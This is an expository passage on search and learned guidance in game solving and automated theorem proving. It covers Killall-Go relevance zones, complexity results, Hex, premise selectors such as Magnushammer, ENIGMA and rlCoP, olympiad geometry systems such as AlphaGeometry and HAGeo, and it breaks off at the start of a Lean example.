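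In that opening, much of the gain came from choosing an easier win. At one position, the original network gave White's move A a probability of 0.416 and move B 0.133, and the fixed solver searched 1.48 billion positions under A. The updated solver switched to B and solved the position after searching 136 million in total, about a twelfth of the fixed solver's total there. Both moves won, but B had a much smaller certificate. Better guidance can therefore reduce search by choosing among winning moves as well as by avoiding losing ones, although the search cannot be smaller than the smallest certificate.

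Training the original network took only 52 hours on one graphics card, while solving the 16 openings took the equivalent of about 600 card-hours with the updated network and 2,550 with the fixed one. However, Wu, Guei and colleagues left other plausible black moves out of the comparison because neither solver could settle them within a day.

Their solver also shortens the certificate by identifying the part of the board on which White's win depends, called a relevance zone. If Black plays outside the zone, the same win still works, so one proof covers all of those replies. Suppose Black has 40 legal moves at each of five turns, 12 of them inside the zone. Treating the other 28 as a single case leaves 13 cases per turn, which reduces the number of combinations from about 100 million to about 370,000.

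Later work has reduced the search further, but no one has published a proof for the whole 7-by-7 game. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (Tsai and colleagues, 2024) cut search time by 10% to 20% by computing in advance many positions in which neither side can safely capture the other. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes relevance zones combined with a continually updated proof cost network as the state of the art, and tries to shrink the zones. In ordinary Go, the largest board that Tsai and colleagues list as fully solved is 5 by 6, although programs have been superhuman on the full board for about a decade.

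### What the hardness theorems cover

Theorists measure how hard a game is in general by extending it to an n-by-n board and asking how the time needed to find the winner from any given position grows with n. Extended this way, chess, checkers and Go under Japanese rules are all complete for exponential time. This means that an algorithm can solve them in time exponential in some power of n, and that every other problem solvable within such a limit can be translated into them quickly. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so these games have none either. This result doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture, unlike hardness claims that assume P ≠ NP.

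Each move in Hex or Othello fills a cell, so a game can't have more moves than the board has cells. Their n-by-n versions are complete for polynomial space instead, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and no limit on time. Most theorists expect such problems to need exponential time as well, but nobody has proved it.

These worst-case theorems concern only how difficulty grows with n, so they don't show how hard 8-by-8 chess is. The exponential-time result would hold even if every board up to 100 by 100 were easy. It also concerns arbitrary positions, including ones constructed to be difficult, and the starting position on a given board may be much easier than the worst of these.

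The result rules out any single fast algorithm, learned or not, that plays perfectly on all boards. It leaves open whether a separate network of moderate size could play perfectly on each board. Even if such networks exist, no fast deterministic training procedure could produce all of them, because training and then running them would together be a fast algorithm of the kind ruled out.

### Hex: proving the winner without search

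The first player can always win Hex from an empty n-by-n board. Hex can't end in a draw, because exactly one player has a winning chain on a full board, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy from then on. If the strategy called for the cell that already held the extra stone, the first player would place another stone anywhere and continue. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too. Both players can't win, so the first player must be the one with the winning strategy.

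This argument, called strategy stealing, is due to the mathematician John Nash. It replaces a search that would grow exponentially with the size of the board. It doesn't help in chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage, or in Othello, where an extra disc can hurt. Even in Hex, the solution is ultra-weak, because the argument proves only that a winning strategy exists and gives no opening move or replies to the opponent's moves.

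Finding an actual strategy still takes search. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) credits Pawlewicz and Hayward with solving the 9-by-9 board in 2013, using a parallel search that works on whichever position seems to need the least further proof. Nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.

No search is needed on a Hex board with one side a cell longer than the other. The player with the shorter distance to cross can win even when moving second. The cells can be paired so that answering each of the opponent's moves in the partner cell always blocks the opponent's connection. On a 10-by-11 board, the whole strategy is a list of 55 pairs, and a single proof covers every possible sequence of moves. Nobody has found such a rule for square boards of every size.

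## Premise selection and learned guidance in automatic provers

Unlike a program that solves a game, a theorem prover has no opponent whose every reply it must answer. Many automatic provers work in first-order logic, a formal language that can express "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". To prove a statement, such a prover assumes it is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction.

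The prover first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Suppose the library contains "x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", and the goal is "12 is even". The prover adds the clause "12 is not even". Combining it with the rule about multiples of 4 gives "12 is not a multiple of 4". Combining that with the fact about 12 leaves a clause with no alternatives, which can't hold, so the goal is true.

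E and Vampire, two of the strongest provers of this kind, divide their clauses into processed and waiting sets. In each round, the prover picks a waiting clause, combines it in every permitted way with the processed ones, and adds the results to the waiting set. After n rounds it has considered about n²/2 pairs. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a proof that the rational numbers between a and b come arbitrarily close to every point from a to b. The search took 4,883 rounds and generated about 400,000 clauses, and the finished proof has 359 steps.

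These provers never undo a step, so a bad pick doesn't ruin the search. But a useless clause stays in the prover's set of clauses and combines with later ones to make more useless clauses. Learned models can limit this by choosing which library facts to supply before the search starts and which clause to pick next during the search.

### Choosing facts from the library

Lean's main library and its core files contain about 265,000 facts, and a typical human proof uses about 12 of them. If each fact were a single clause, a prover that received them all would have 35 billion pairs to consider before deriving anything, compared with 496 pairs if it received only 32 facts.

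Alemi, Chollet and Een brought deep learning to this work in *DeepMath* (2016), training networks on the library of Mizar, a proof assistant dating from the 1970s. Their dataset has 32,524 statements to prove, each with about eight useful facts and eight useless ones, according to *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019). *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) describes the early approach as classification, in which a network predicts whether a given fact helps prove a given statement.

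Such a balanced dataset makes the problem look easier than it is. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would do well on eight useful and eight useless facts. In a library of 100,000 facts, it would keep about seven of the eight useful ones along with 10,000 useless ones. A selector for a whole library therefore has to rank the useful facts very near the top.

Recent premise selectors use a network to convert the text of the goal and of each fact into a vector of several hundred numbers. A fact's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the goal's, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The prover receives the k facts with the highest scores.

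Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, trained such a network on 5.8 million pairs, each consisting of a goal and a fact from its human proof. At each training step, the network compares a goal with one fact that its proof uses and about 1,000 that it doesn't. If s is the cosine for the useful fact, training increases the share

exp(s/0.05) / (sum of exp(t/0.05) over the cosines t of all the facts compared).

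If the useful fact scores 0.8 and each of the other 1,000 facts scores 0.4, the useful fact's share is about 75%. If it scored 0.6, its share would be only 5%, so training pushes its score well above the others.

This is another case of amortised search. The server computes the library's vectors once and stores them, so each new goal needs one pass through the network and many simple multiplications. Selection takes about a second on a server without a graphics card. Training the largest version took 6.5 days on one graphics card.

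The method's weakness is that the network processes the goal and each fact separately. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023), built for the proof assistant Isabelle, adds a slower second stage. It uses vectors to pick 1,024 facts from the 30,000 to 50,000 typically available, then processes the goal together with each of them and reranks them. It tries the top fact, the top two, the top four and so on with different tactics, allowing two seconds per attempt.

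Magnushammer proved 59.5% of 1,000 test theorems, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer, the standard hammer for the proof assistant Isabelle. A hammer selects facts, passes the problem to external provers, and rebuilds any proof they find inside the proof assistant. Magnushammer differs from Sledgehammer both in how it selects facts and in giving them directly to Isabelle's tactics instead of to external provers. Mikuła and colleagues also tested the same tactics with facts ranked by matching words, which better isolates the effect of selection. That version proved 30.6% of the theorems, so the trained ranking nearly doubled the success rate. About 4,000 training examples were enough to overtake Sledgehammer, though the full dataset included alternative proofs that took 150,000 processor-hours to generate.

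Zhu and colleagues tested several selectors with the same hammer on 500 theorems from Lean's library. In the last column, a theorem counts as proved if any of four settings of the hammer proved it.

| Source of the facts | Needed facts among the top 32 | Proved, full hammer | Proved, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| MePo, a hand-written filter | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
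| ReProver, trained to help choose the next tactic | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| Their own selector, largest version | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| The human proof | All | 41.0% | 43.0% |

The full hammer did worse with ReProver's facts than with no facts at all, so bad selection can hurt performance. The new selector roughly doubled the proof rate, but even with the facts from the human proof, 57% of the theorems remained unproved. Better selection can't help with some of these, because they needed induction or arithmetic, which the hammer's provers don't support, or used features of Lean that the hammer couldn't translate for an external prover.

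The facts used in a human proof aren't always the best ones for a program. A theorem about prime divisors of Fibonacci numbers has a 122-line human proof by induction, which the provers of Jakubův and colleagues could not reproduce. Their premise selector found a different lemma, about the greatest common divisor of two Fibonacci numbers, which reduced the search and led to a 159-step proof without induction.

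### Choosing the next clause

A successful proof search provides training data. The clauses the prover picked that ended up in the proof are positive examples, and the other clauses it picked are negative ones. ENIGMA, a series of learned extensions to the prover E, trains a model on these examples and adds a queue that puts the clauses the model rates highest first. E picks about half its clauses from this queue and half by its usual rules, which worked better than using the model alone. The developers then run the improved prover, collect the new proofs, and train again.

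Deep networks are slow compared with the provers they guide. Loos, Irving and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, added deep networks to the prover E and found that judging one clause on an ordinary processor took as long as several hundred to several thousand prover steps. A search guided entirely by the network often processed only 1% as many clauses as one guided by fast rules. If guidance slows the prover by a factor of 100, it has to cut the number of clauses processed by a factor of more than 100 to save time.

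Their solution was to use the network for half the time and then let fast rules finish from the clauses it had chosen. They also mixed the network's picks with those of hand-written rules. ENIGMA avoided the problem at first by using simpler models. *ENIGMA* (2017) used a fast linear classifier, and *ENIGMA-NG* (2019) added neural networks and decision trees. Later versions combine models of different speeds. In the search about rational numbers, the filters handled the roughly 400,000 generated clauses as follows:

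1. A fast model judged pairs of parent clauses and set aside 133,869 of their offspring, which the prover could still recover if it ran out of others.
2. A logical test removed 83,871 clauses that others made redundant.
3. A set of decision trees rejected another 64,364.
4. A graph neural network, the slowest and most accurate model, judged the remaining 125,489 in 176 batches on a server with graphics cards.

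Deepire, a similar extension of Vampire, evaluates each clause only by how the prover derived it, not by its contents. In a 504-second search, this guidance took 18 seconds.

The graph network that ENIGMA has used since *ENIGMA Anonymous* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2020) ignores the names of symbols and uses only how they relate to one another in a problem. It can therefore apply what it has learned to problems with unfamiliar terminology.

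### AlphaGo's method in a simpler prover

E never has to undo a step, so its search doesn't fit a game tree very well. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues instead used a prover that builds a tree of cases and finishes when every branch ends in a contradiction. Each step attaches a clause to an open branch or closes the branch using a contradictory literal higher up on it. A wrong step can make the proof impossible to finish, so the prover has to be able to go back and try alternatives.

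Their program, rlCoP, treats these steps as moves. It runs 2,000 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, commits to one step, and repeats from there. Its selection rule is much like AlphaGo's, and AlphaZero's rule gave practically the same results. Before any training, the program assigns a position the value 0.95^g, where g is the number of open branches, so a position with ten open branches gets about 0.6.

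After a round of proof attempts, the program learns a policy from how often the search visited each step, and a value function from the positions at which it committed to a step. It assigns a value of 0.99^n to a position that led to a proof n steps later, and zero to one from a failed attempt. Both models are sets of decision trees, because deep networks weren't clearly better and ran more slowly.

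Kaliszyk and colleagues compared rlCoP with mlCoP, a conventional prover that uses the same logical steps and tries shorter proofs before longer ones. On 2,003 Mizar problems, with 200,000 steps per problem, the results were:

| Prover | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 434 |
| Tree search without learning | 770 |
| mlCoP | 876 |
| Tree search with learned value function only, best round | 856 |
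| Tree search with learned policy only, best round | 1,087 |
| Tree search with both, after 20 rounds | 1,235 |

The policy helped much more than the value function, but the two worked best together. Since rlCoP trained on its attempts at these same problems, a larger experiment kept 3,252 problems out of training. rlCoP proved 1,624 of them, 42% more than the 1,143 mlCoP proved in the same number of steps.

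Running the models slowed the prover from about 64,000 steps per second to 16,000, so an equal number of steps doesn't mean equal time. Kaliszyk and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal time, but their other results allow an estimate. On the full set of 32,524 problems, ten times as many steps raised mlCoP's success rate from 35.6% to 41.4%. In equal time, mlCoP could take four times as many steps as rlCoP, which would add about 3.5 percentage points and bring it to roughly 39% on the test problems. At 49.9%, rlCoP would still solve nearly 30% more problems.

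Even so, E proved 91% of the full set in three seconds. The comparison favors E because the set contains only problems that E or Vampire had already solved. Kaliszyk and colleagues got a more informative result by switching off E's features. E still proved 71% with only a simple rule for picking clauses, but 38% when they also removed its ordering rules. These rules make E, for example, replace the more complicated side of an equation with the simpler one and never the reverse. Nearly all the problems involve equations, and this hand-written restriction removed more search than rlCoP's learning did.

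Rawson and Reger (2021), in *Automated Theorem Proving, Fast and Slow*, found a way to guide a similar prover, lazyCoP, without slowing it down. The search runs on an ordinary processor without waiting for the network, which runs on a graphics card and evaluates positions along the most promising path, starting from the root. On one test problem, the network evaluated about 200 positions per second while the search took 70,000 steps per second, or fewer than one position for every 300 steps. That seems to be enough because a decision near the root affects everything below it.

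With ten seconds of real time per problem, lazyCoP went from proving 1,289 (64%) of the same 2,003 problems to proving 1,403 (70%). Rawson and Reger trained and tested on the same set, so it's hard to say how well the policy would transfer. But the network learned only from completed proofs, so it can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that lazyCoP had not already proved.

Learned guidance can also be useful even if it slows the search slightly. In *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, Gauthier (2021) added a value network to a prover that searches over tactics. This increased the share of time spent creating positions from 3.7% to 13.3%, but with 30 seconds per theorem, the prover proved 8,913 theorems, compared with 8,812 without the network.

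### The Mizar library after ten years

Kaliszyk and Urban reported in *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013) that automatic provers could prove 40.6% of the theorems in the Mizar library. In 2014 Urban offered to bet up to 10,000 euros that the figure would reach 60% within ten years. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* describes the attempt to reach 60% on the same version of the library, which has 57,897 theorems. The table separates results by the source of the facts and the time allowed per theorem.

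| Prover | Facts chosen by | Time limit | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination of methods, 2013 | Program | 420 s | 40.6% |
| Best single method, 2023 | Program | 30 s | About 40% |
| Best combination of methods, 2023 | Program | 420 s | 58.4% |
| E without learned guidance | Human proof | 120 s | 38.2% |
| ENIGMA | Human proof | 120 s | 59.7% |
| All attempts combined, 2023 | Either | No common limit | 75.5% |

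The 58.4% comes from 2,896 theorems kept out of training. The 75.5% includes every theorem that any method proved during about 17 months of experiments, so it doesn't describe what a user could expect from one run. ENIGMA's 59.7% includes theorems it had trained on, but it also proved 44% of 13,370 theorems from a later version of the library, compared with 28% for E. More than half of these later theorems use new terms.

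Most of the rise from 40.6% to 58.4% probably came from choosing facts better rather than from guiding the search, though the provers and hardware had also improved since 2013. Jakubův and colleagues also gave the new selections of facts to provers without learned guidance. Within 420 seconds, E proved 49.4% of a development set and Vampire 53.0%. ENIGMA with its graph network reached 57.7%, 4.7 points more than Vampire. These figures are a little optimistic because the researchers picked the best selections for each prover on that same set.

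Guidance adds less to a combination of methods, because one method can find what another misses. The final portfolio makes 95 short attempts, most lasting two to five seconds, with different facts and settings.

The developers used more than three million proofs for training and saved 15,920 versions of the graph network, and their longest training run took 12 days. That much effort is easier to justify for a library that many people use than for one theorem.

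### A smaller exponent or a constant factor

As in chess, cutting search effort by a constant factor adds a fixed number of steps to the longest proof a prover can find, while lowering the effective branching factor, and so the exponent, multiplies that length.

rlCoP's gain is compatible with both. If mlCoP kept improving at the same slow rate, it would need several hundred times as many steps to match rlCoP on the test problems. Call the factor 400, and suppose mlCoP can just reach proofs of 40 steps within its limit of 200,000, which means an effective branching factor of 1.36. A constant factor of 400 would extend its reach to about 60 steps. But reducing the branching factor by only 14% would produce the same 400-fold saving on a 40-step proof, and it would extend the reach to about 79 steps.

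The same 14% reduction makes up for guidance that slows the prover fourfold on proofs longer than about nine steps, and a thousandfold on proofs longer than about 46. On shorter proofs the unguided prover would finish sooner, which is a good reason to try fast rules first.

Proofs from the Mizar experiments seem to suggest that the exponential growth has almost disappeared:

| Theorem | Steps in the proof | Clauses picked | Picks per step |
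|---|---|---|---|
| There is always a larger prime | 83 | 734 | 9 |
| Derivative of tan(ln x) | 326 | 3,136 | 10 |
| Rational numbers between a and b | 359 | 4,883 | 14 |
| A test for when a commutative ring is a field | 493 | 4,481 | 9 |
| Values of the inverse secant | 619 | 5,344 | 9 |
| A formula for an infinite ordinal number | 1,193 | 38,065 | 32 |

The longest of these proofs has 14 times as many steps as the shortest and took 52 times as many picks. If the number of picks had grown exponentially, even by a factor of only 1.05 per added step, the longest proof would have taken more than 10^23 times as many as the shortest. However, the researchers chose which successes to present, and a theorem whose search grew exponentially would have run out of time and never made the list. Several of the longer proofs also consist largely of routine calculation, where there may be few plausible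 choices at each step.

Across the whole library, many theorems still need much more search. On the held-out theorems, the final portfolio proved 35.0% in its first two seconds, 49.6% in 29 seconds and 58.4% in 420 seconds. Each increase multiplied the time by about 14.5, but the first added 14.6 percentage points and the second added 8.8, partly because the most productive attempts come first. Mikuła and colleagues likewise saw little benefit from giving a single attempt more than two seconds, and gained more by varying the tactics and the number of facts.

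Premise selection probably reduces the exponent, since it leaves each clause with fewer others to combine with, but it helps only if the selection includes the premises the proof needs. There is weaker evidence that guidance inside the prover reduces the exponent. Running a guided and an unguided prover on the same theorems at several time limits would help test this, because a smaller exponent should widen the gap between them as the limit rises. The published comparisons of rlCoP, lazyCoP and ENIGMA mostly use one time limit for each.

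Rawson and Reger's training data give a rough measure of the extra length. Without guidance, lazyCoP proved 1,289 theorems in about 13 nontrivial steps each. The guided versions proved another 137, with proofs that averaged at least 22 steps.

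## Olympiad geometry: learned constructions against hand-written rules

Proof search in plane geometry has two parts. The first is deduction from the points already in the diagram. Ten points define at most 45 lines, which allows about four million (45^4) statements of the form "the angle between these two lines equals the angle between those two". A program can apply its rules until nothing new follows. The second part is auxiliary construction, which means adding something to the diagram, such as a midpoint or a circle. The choices are unlimited because every new point makes further constructions possible.

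To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. But whether a proof needs such a construction depends on the rules available. Pappus proved the same theorem without D by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image.

### AlphaGeometry

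Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. The program uses a language model to choose constructions and a conventional engine to make deductions. The engine alternates between fixed geometric rules and algebra, treating angles, ratios and lengths as unknowns in linear equations. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since both b and d equal half of a + c. The engine usually derives everything it can within seconds or minutes.

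Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data:

1. A program builds a random diagram, and the engine derives everything it can.
2. For each derived fact, the program traces back which points and steps its proof used.
3. If the proof used points that the statement of the fact doesn't need, the program moves them from the problem to the proof. They become constructions for the model to learn.

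A 72-hour run on 100,000 processors produced 100 million different theorems, nine million of them with auxiliary constructions. The model, which has 151 million parameters, trained first on all the theorems and then on just those with auxiliary constructions.

To solve a problem, the program first runs the engine. If the engine fails, the program adds a construction generated by the model and runs the engine again. It searches for constructions with beam search. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model generates 32 continuations of each partial solution, and the program keeps only the 512 to which the model assigns the highest probability. This allows almost 250,000 suggestions per problem.

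The test consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students, on which gold medallists average 25.9.

| Program | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written construction rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry with 8 partial solutions per round instead of 512 | 21 |
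| AlphaGeometry with 2 rounds instead of 16 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry trained on 20% of the data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems alone, and adding the model let it solve 11 more. It still solved seven of those 11 when the width of the search was cut by a factor of 64. The gap between AlphaGeometry and the hand-written rules was much smaller on a set of 231 mostly easier problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the rules solved 92.2%.

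### AlphaGeometry 2 and its point E

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to AlphaGeometry with nearly every part changed. The new system's formal language covers 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. On 25 hard problems, its deduction engine takes 3.4 seconds on average, down from 1,180. The training set grew to 300 million theorems, half of them with constructions. Several search trees now run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

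AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems in the original test. On a larger set of 50, covering every IMO geometry problem from those years, it solved 42, compared with 27 for AlphaGeometry and 16 for the new engine alone. It also solved the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO within 30 seconds. (DeepMind's other entry, AlphaProof, works in Lean, whose library then lacked the geometry to state many such problems, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.)

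The 2024 problem gives a triangle ABC with AB < AC < BC. Its inscribed circle has centre I, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the inscribed circle. The task is to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

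1. AlphaGeometry 2 adds E, the point on line BI that makes AEB a right angle.
2. Angle YIB is also a right angle, and BI bisects the angle at B, so triangles ABE and YBI are similar.
3. L is equally far from A and E, and P is equally far from I and C. Angles ALE and IPC both equal angle ABC, so triangles ALE and IPC are similar too.
4. Comparing ratios of sides then shows that triangle ALI is similar to CPX, and AKI to BPY. This gives ∠AIL = ∠CXP and ∠AIK = ∠BYP. (Chervonyi and colleagues print ∠CPX for the first, apparently a slip.)
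5. Angles AIL and AIK together make KIL. Angles CXP and BYP are two of the angles of triangle PXY, and YPX is the third, so KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

The model's suggestions still needed a lot of search. Of the 26 problems that AlphaGeometry 2 solved but its engine alone could not, the model's single most likely output solved only two. With 32 random samples and no tree search, the model solved nine. A chess network's first choice is right far more often. A value function may also help. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, a similar program with one. Chervonyi and colleagues report that it solved all 30 benchmark problems with the value function and 28 without.

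### Solving the equations instead

In 1978, the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a method that needs no constructions, because it replaces the diagram with coordinates. Each hypothesis becomes a polynomial equation. The program rearranges the equations so that each introduces one new coordinate, then divides the polynomial for the conclusion by each in turn. If the last remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

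For example, put A at (−1, 0) and B at (1, 0), and let C = (x, y) lie on the circle with diameter AB. The hypothesis is x² + y² − 1 = 0. Lines CA and CB are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. The left side expands to x² + y² − 1, so dividing it by the hypothesis polynomial leaves no remainder, and the angle at C is a right angle.

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems, with 48 hours allowed for each. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 15 with it on a laptop, although their software couldn't express four of the 30. The method solved 14 problems within five seconds and one in three minutes. On the others it usually ran out of memory. Together, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine solved 21 problems without any learning. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry solved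 27.

Wu's method solved Problem 3 from 2021, which AlphaGeometry had failed, within five seconds. AlphaGeometry 2 reportedly had to add more than ten points to solve it. Describing the problem differently removed the need to search, as it did with the dominoes on the cut chessboard. But the proof is a long calculation with polynomials, which few readers would find enlightening. Chervonyi and colleagues note that many contestants also use algebra, reliably solving hard geometry problems with complex numbers. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) includes a language model's full-mark solution, also using complex numbers, to a problem from the 2026 US olympiad.

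### Random points and simple rules

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) challenges AlphaGeometry more directly. Its program, HAGeo, keeps AlphaGeometry's loop of constructing and deducing but has no neural network. It calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for points where three lines happen to meet, and for midpoints, reflections and feet of perpendiculars that happen to lie on another line or circle. These points become candidates for construction. In each attempt, HAGeo adds constructions in six rounds, choosing at random from the candidates and some arbitrary constructions, and then runs the deduction engine.

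AlphaGeometry 2's point E, the foot of the perpendicular from A to BI, fits these rules and always lies on line KL. DeepMind's geometry experts counted the solution that uses E among those showing "superhuman creativity", but a program could have listed E as a candidate after a simple numerical check. HAGeo solved the same problem in under 20 seconds, though it may not have used E.

On the 30 IMO problems, Duan and colleagues' engine solved 15 alone, 25 with 4,096 attempts at adding random points, and 28 with HAGeo's rules. So of the 15 problems that needed constructions, random choice was enough for ten and simple rules for three more, leaving two that might have needed a learned model. Duan and colleagues also lowered AlphaGeometry's score to 24, because its published proof of a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line.

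The engine's speed made this possible. It averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.8 seconds for AlphaGeometry's engine. At those speeds, 4,096 attempts on the 64-core test machine would take about two minutes with the new engine and 46 minutes with AlphaGeometry's.

Duan and colleagues then collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
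|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

The hand-written rules clearly help. With four times as many attempts, the random method solved only 14 more problems. If it kept improving at that rate, it would need several hundred times as many attempts as HAGeo to solve 263 problems.

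The comparison with AlphaGeometry is less fair. Duan and colleagues kept 16 partial solutions per round instead of 512 so that AlphaGeometry's search would fit on the test machine. AlphaGeometry also used its own slower engine, so the table doesn't separate the quality of its constructions from that of its deductions.

### The same engine with and without a model

In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison by running the same engine with their own version of HAGeo's rules and then with a trained two-billion-parameter model.

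| Source of constructions | 30 IMO problems | 95 IMO problems | HAGeo's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo's rules, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

On the largest set, the better model added 175 problems to what the engine could solve alone, and the rules added 167. The rules matched about 95% of the model's gain there, and 10 of its 13 extra problems on the smallest set. The two searches had different kinds of budget, so a gap of eight problems may not mean much. The choice of engine made a bigger difference, since with the same rules and number of attempts, the AlphaGeometry 2 engine solved 231 of these problems, 39 fewer than the GenesisGeo engine.

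HAGeo's rules still draw on geometers' intuition that a point with an unexpected property is often useful, but this could be written down in a few lines. AlphaGeometry learned similar knowledge through training, which took about seven million processor-hours for the data alone. The hand-written rules in the original AlphaGeometry test were fixed templates, and their score of 18 made learning look more necessary than it was.

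Training data now takes much less computation to generate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues generated a million problems with constructions in 28 hours on 50 processor threads, or about 1,400 thread-hours. AlphaGeometry's data took several hundred times as much processor time per problem.

### Harder problems and other subjects

Rules combined with random choice should work worst when a proof needs many particular points. Suppose the program picks six different points at random from a fixed list of 50. A proof that needs two particular points then takes about 80 attempts on average, one that needs four takes about 15,000, and one that needs six takes about 16 million. Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue that search without a model becomes inefficient for this reason, though most of their own model's failures were also on problems that seemed to need long chains of constructions.

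A problem can have proofs that use different numbers of added points. For Problem 6 from 2008, AlphaGeometry 2 reportedly used more than ten, while HAGeo and GenesisGeo each found a proof with two. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that its model often chose different points from AlphaGeometry's, and sometimes fewer. When more constructions work, a random search is more likely to find one that does.

On the hardest problems, the evidence doesn't show which approach is better. HAGeo solved only nine of the 65 problems rated 5 or above, and the restricted AlphaGeometry solved two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts proposed for the IMO but that never appeared on the exam. Nobody seems to have published HAGeo's score on those 30, and DeepMind hasn't released AlphaGeometry 2's model for others to test.

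Some of the later progress came from systems that did more than add points. Zhao, Shen and colleagues built InternGeometry (*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), whose language model also proposes intermediate claims for the engine to prove. It solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, including two that AlphaGeometry 2 had tried and failed to solve, and did significantly worse when it could only add constructions. Like lemmas in other proofs, the claims break the search into shorter parts. InternGeometry still searched a great deal, making up to 256 attempts of 200 steps per problem. Zhao and colleagues stress that it trained on only 13,000 geometry examples, but it started from a general model with 32 billion parameters that had already learned from far more data.

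By 2026, general models, and not only specialised ones, could solve olympiad geometry problems. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol proved Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO in Lean, in 569 lines and about 82 minutes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that systems from Google and OpenAI had already reached gold-medal level at the 2025 contest with proofs in ordinary language. General models are much harder to replace with a short list of rules, because they aren't limited to choosing points in a diagram.

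HAGeo's success probably won't carry over to most other subjects. In geometry, a program can test almost any guess by measuring a diagram, list everything its rules imply within seconds, and often fall back on algebra to settle the question. Trinh and colleagues think their method could work elsewhere, given a formal language, a way to generate random problems, a strong deduction engine and a way to trace its proofs. They acknowledge that combinatorics, for example, still lacks much of this. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) adds that AlphaGeometry's language can't express the bare claim that some object exists, which is common in more advanced mathematics. Euclid's proof that there is always another prime depends on multiplying known primes together and adding one, and the resulting number wouldn't stand out in any diagram.

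## Proof search in Lean: from predicting tactics to open Erdős problems

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes relies on a construction that takes one tactic in Lean. The tactic `let p := minFac (n! + 1)` defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, and the rest of the proof shows that p is larger than n. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, uses this tactic as its example of a step. A tactic may contain any expression that Lean's language allows, so the number of possible first steps is unlimited and no prover can pick one from a complete list.

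The short proof below shows how tactics change the goals. It proves that if p holds, and q or r holds, then p and q both hold or p and r both hold.

```lean
example (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (h : q ∨ r) :
    (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) := by
  cases h with          -- one goal becomes two
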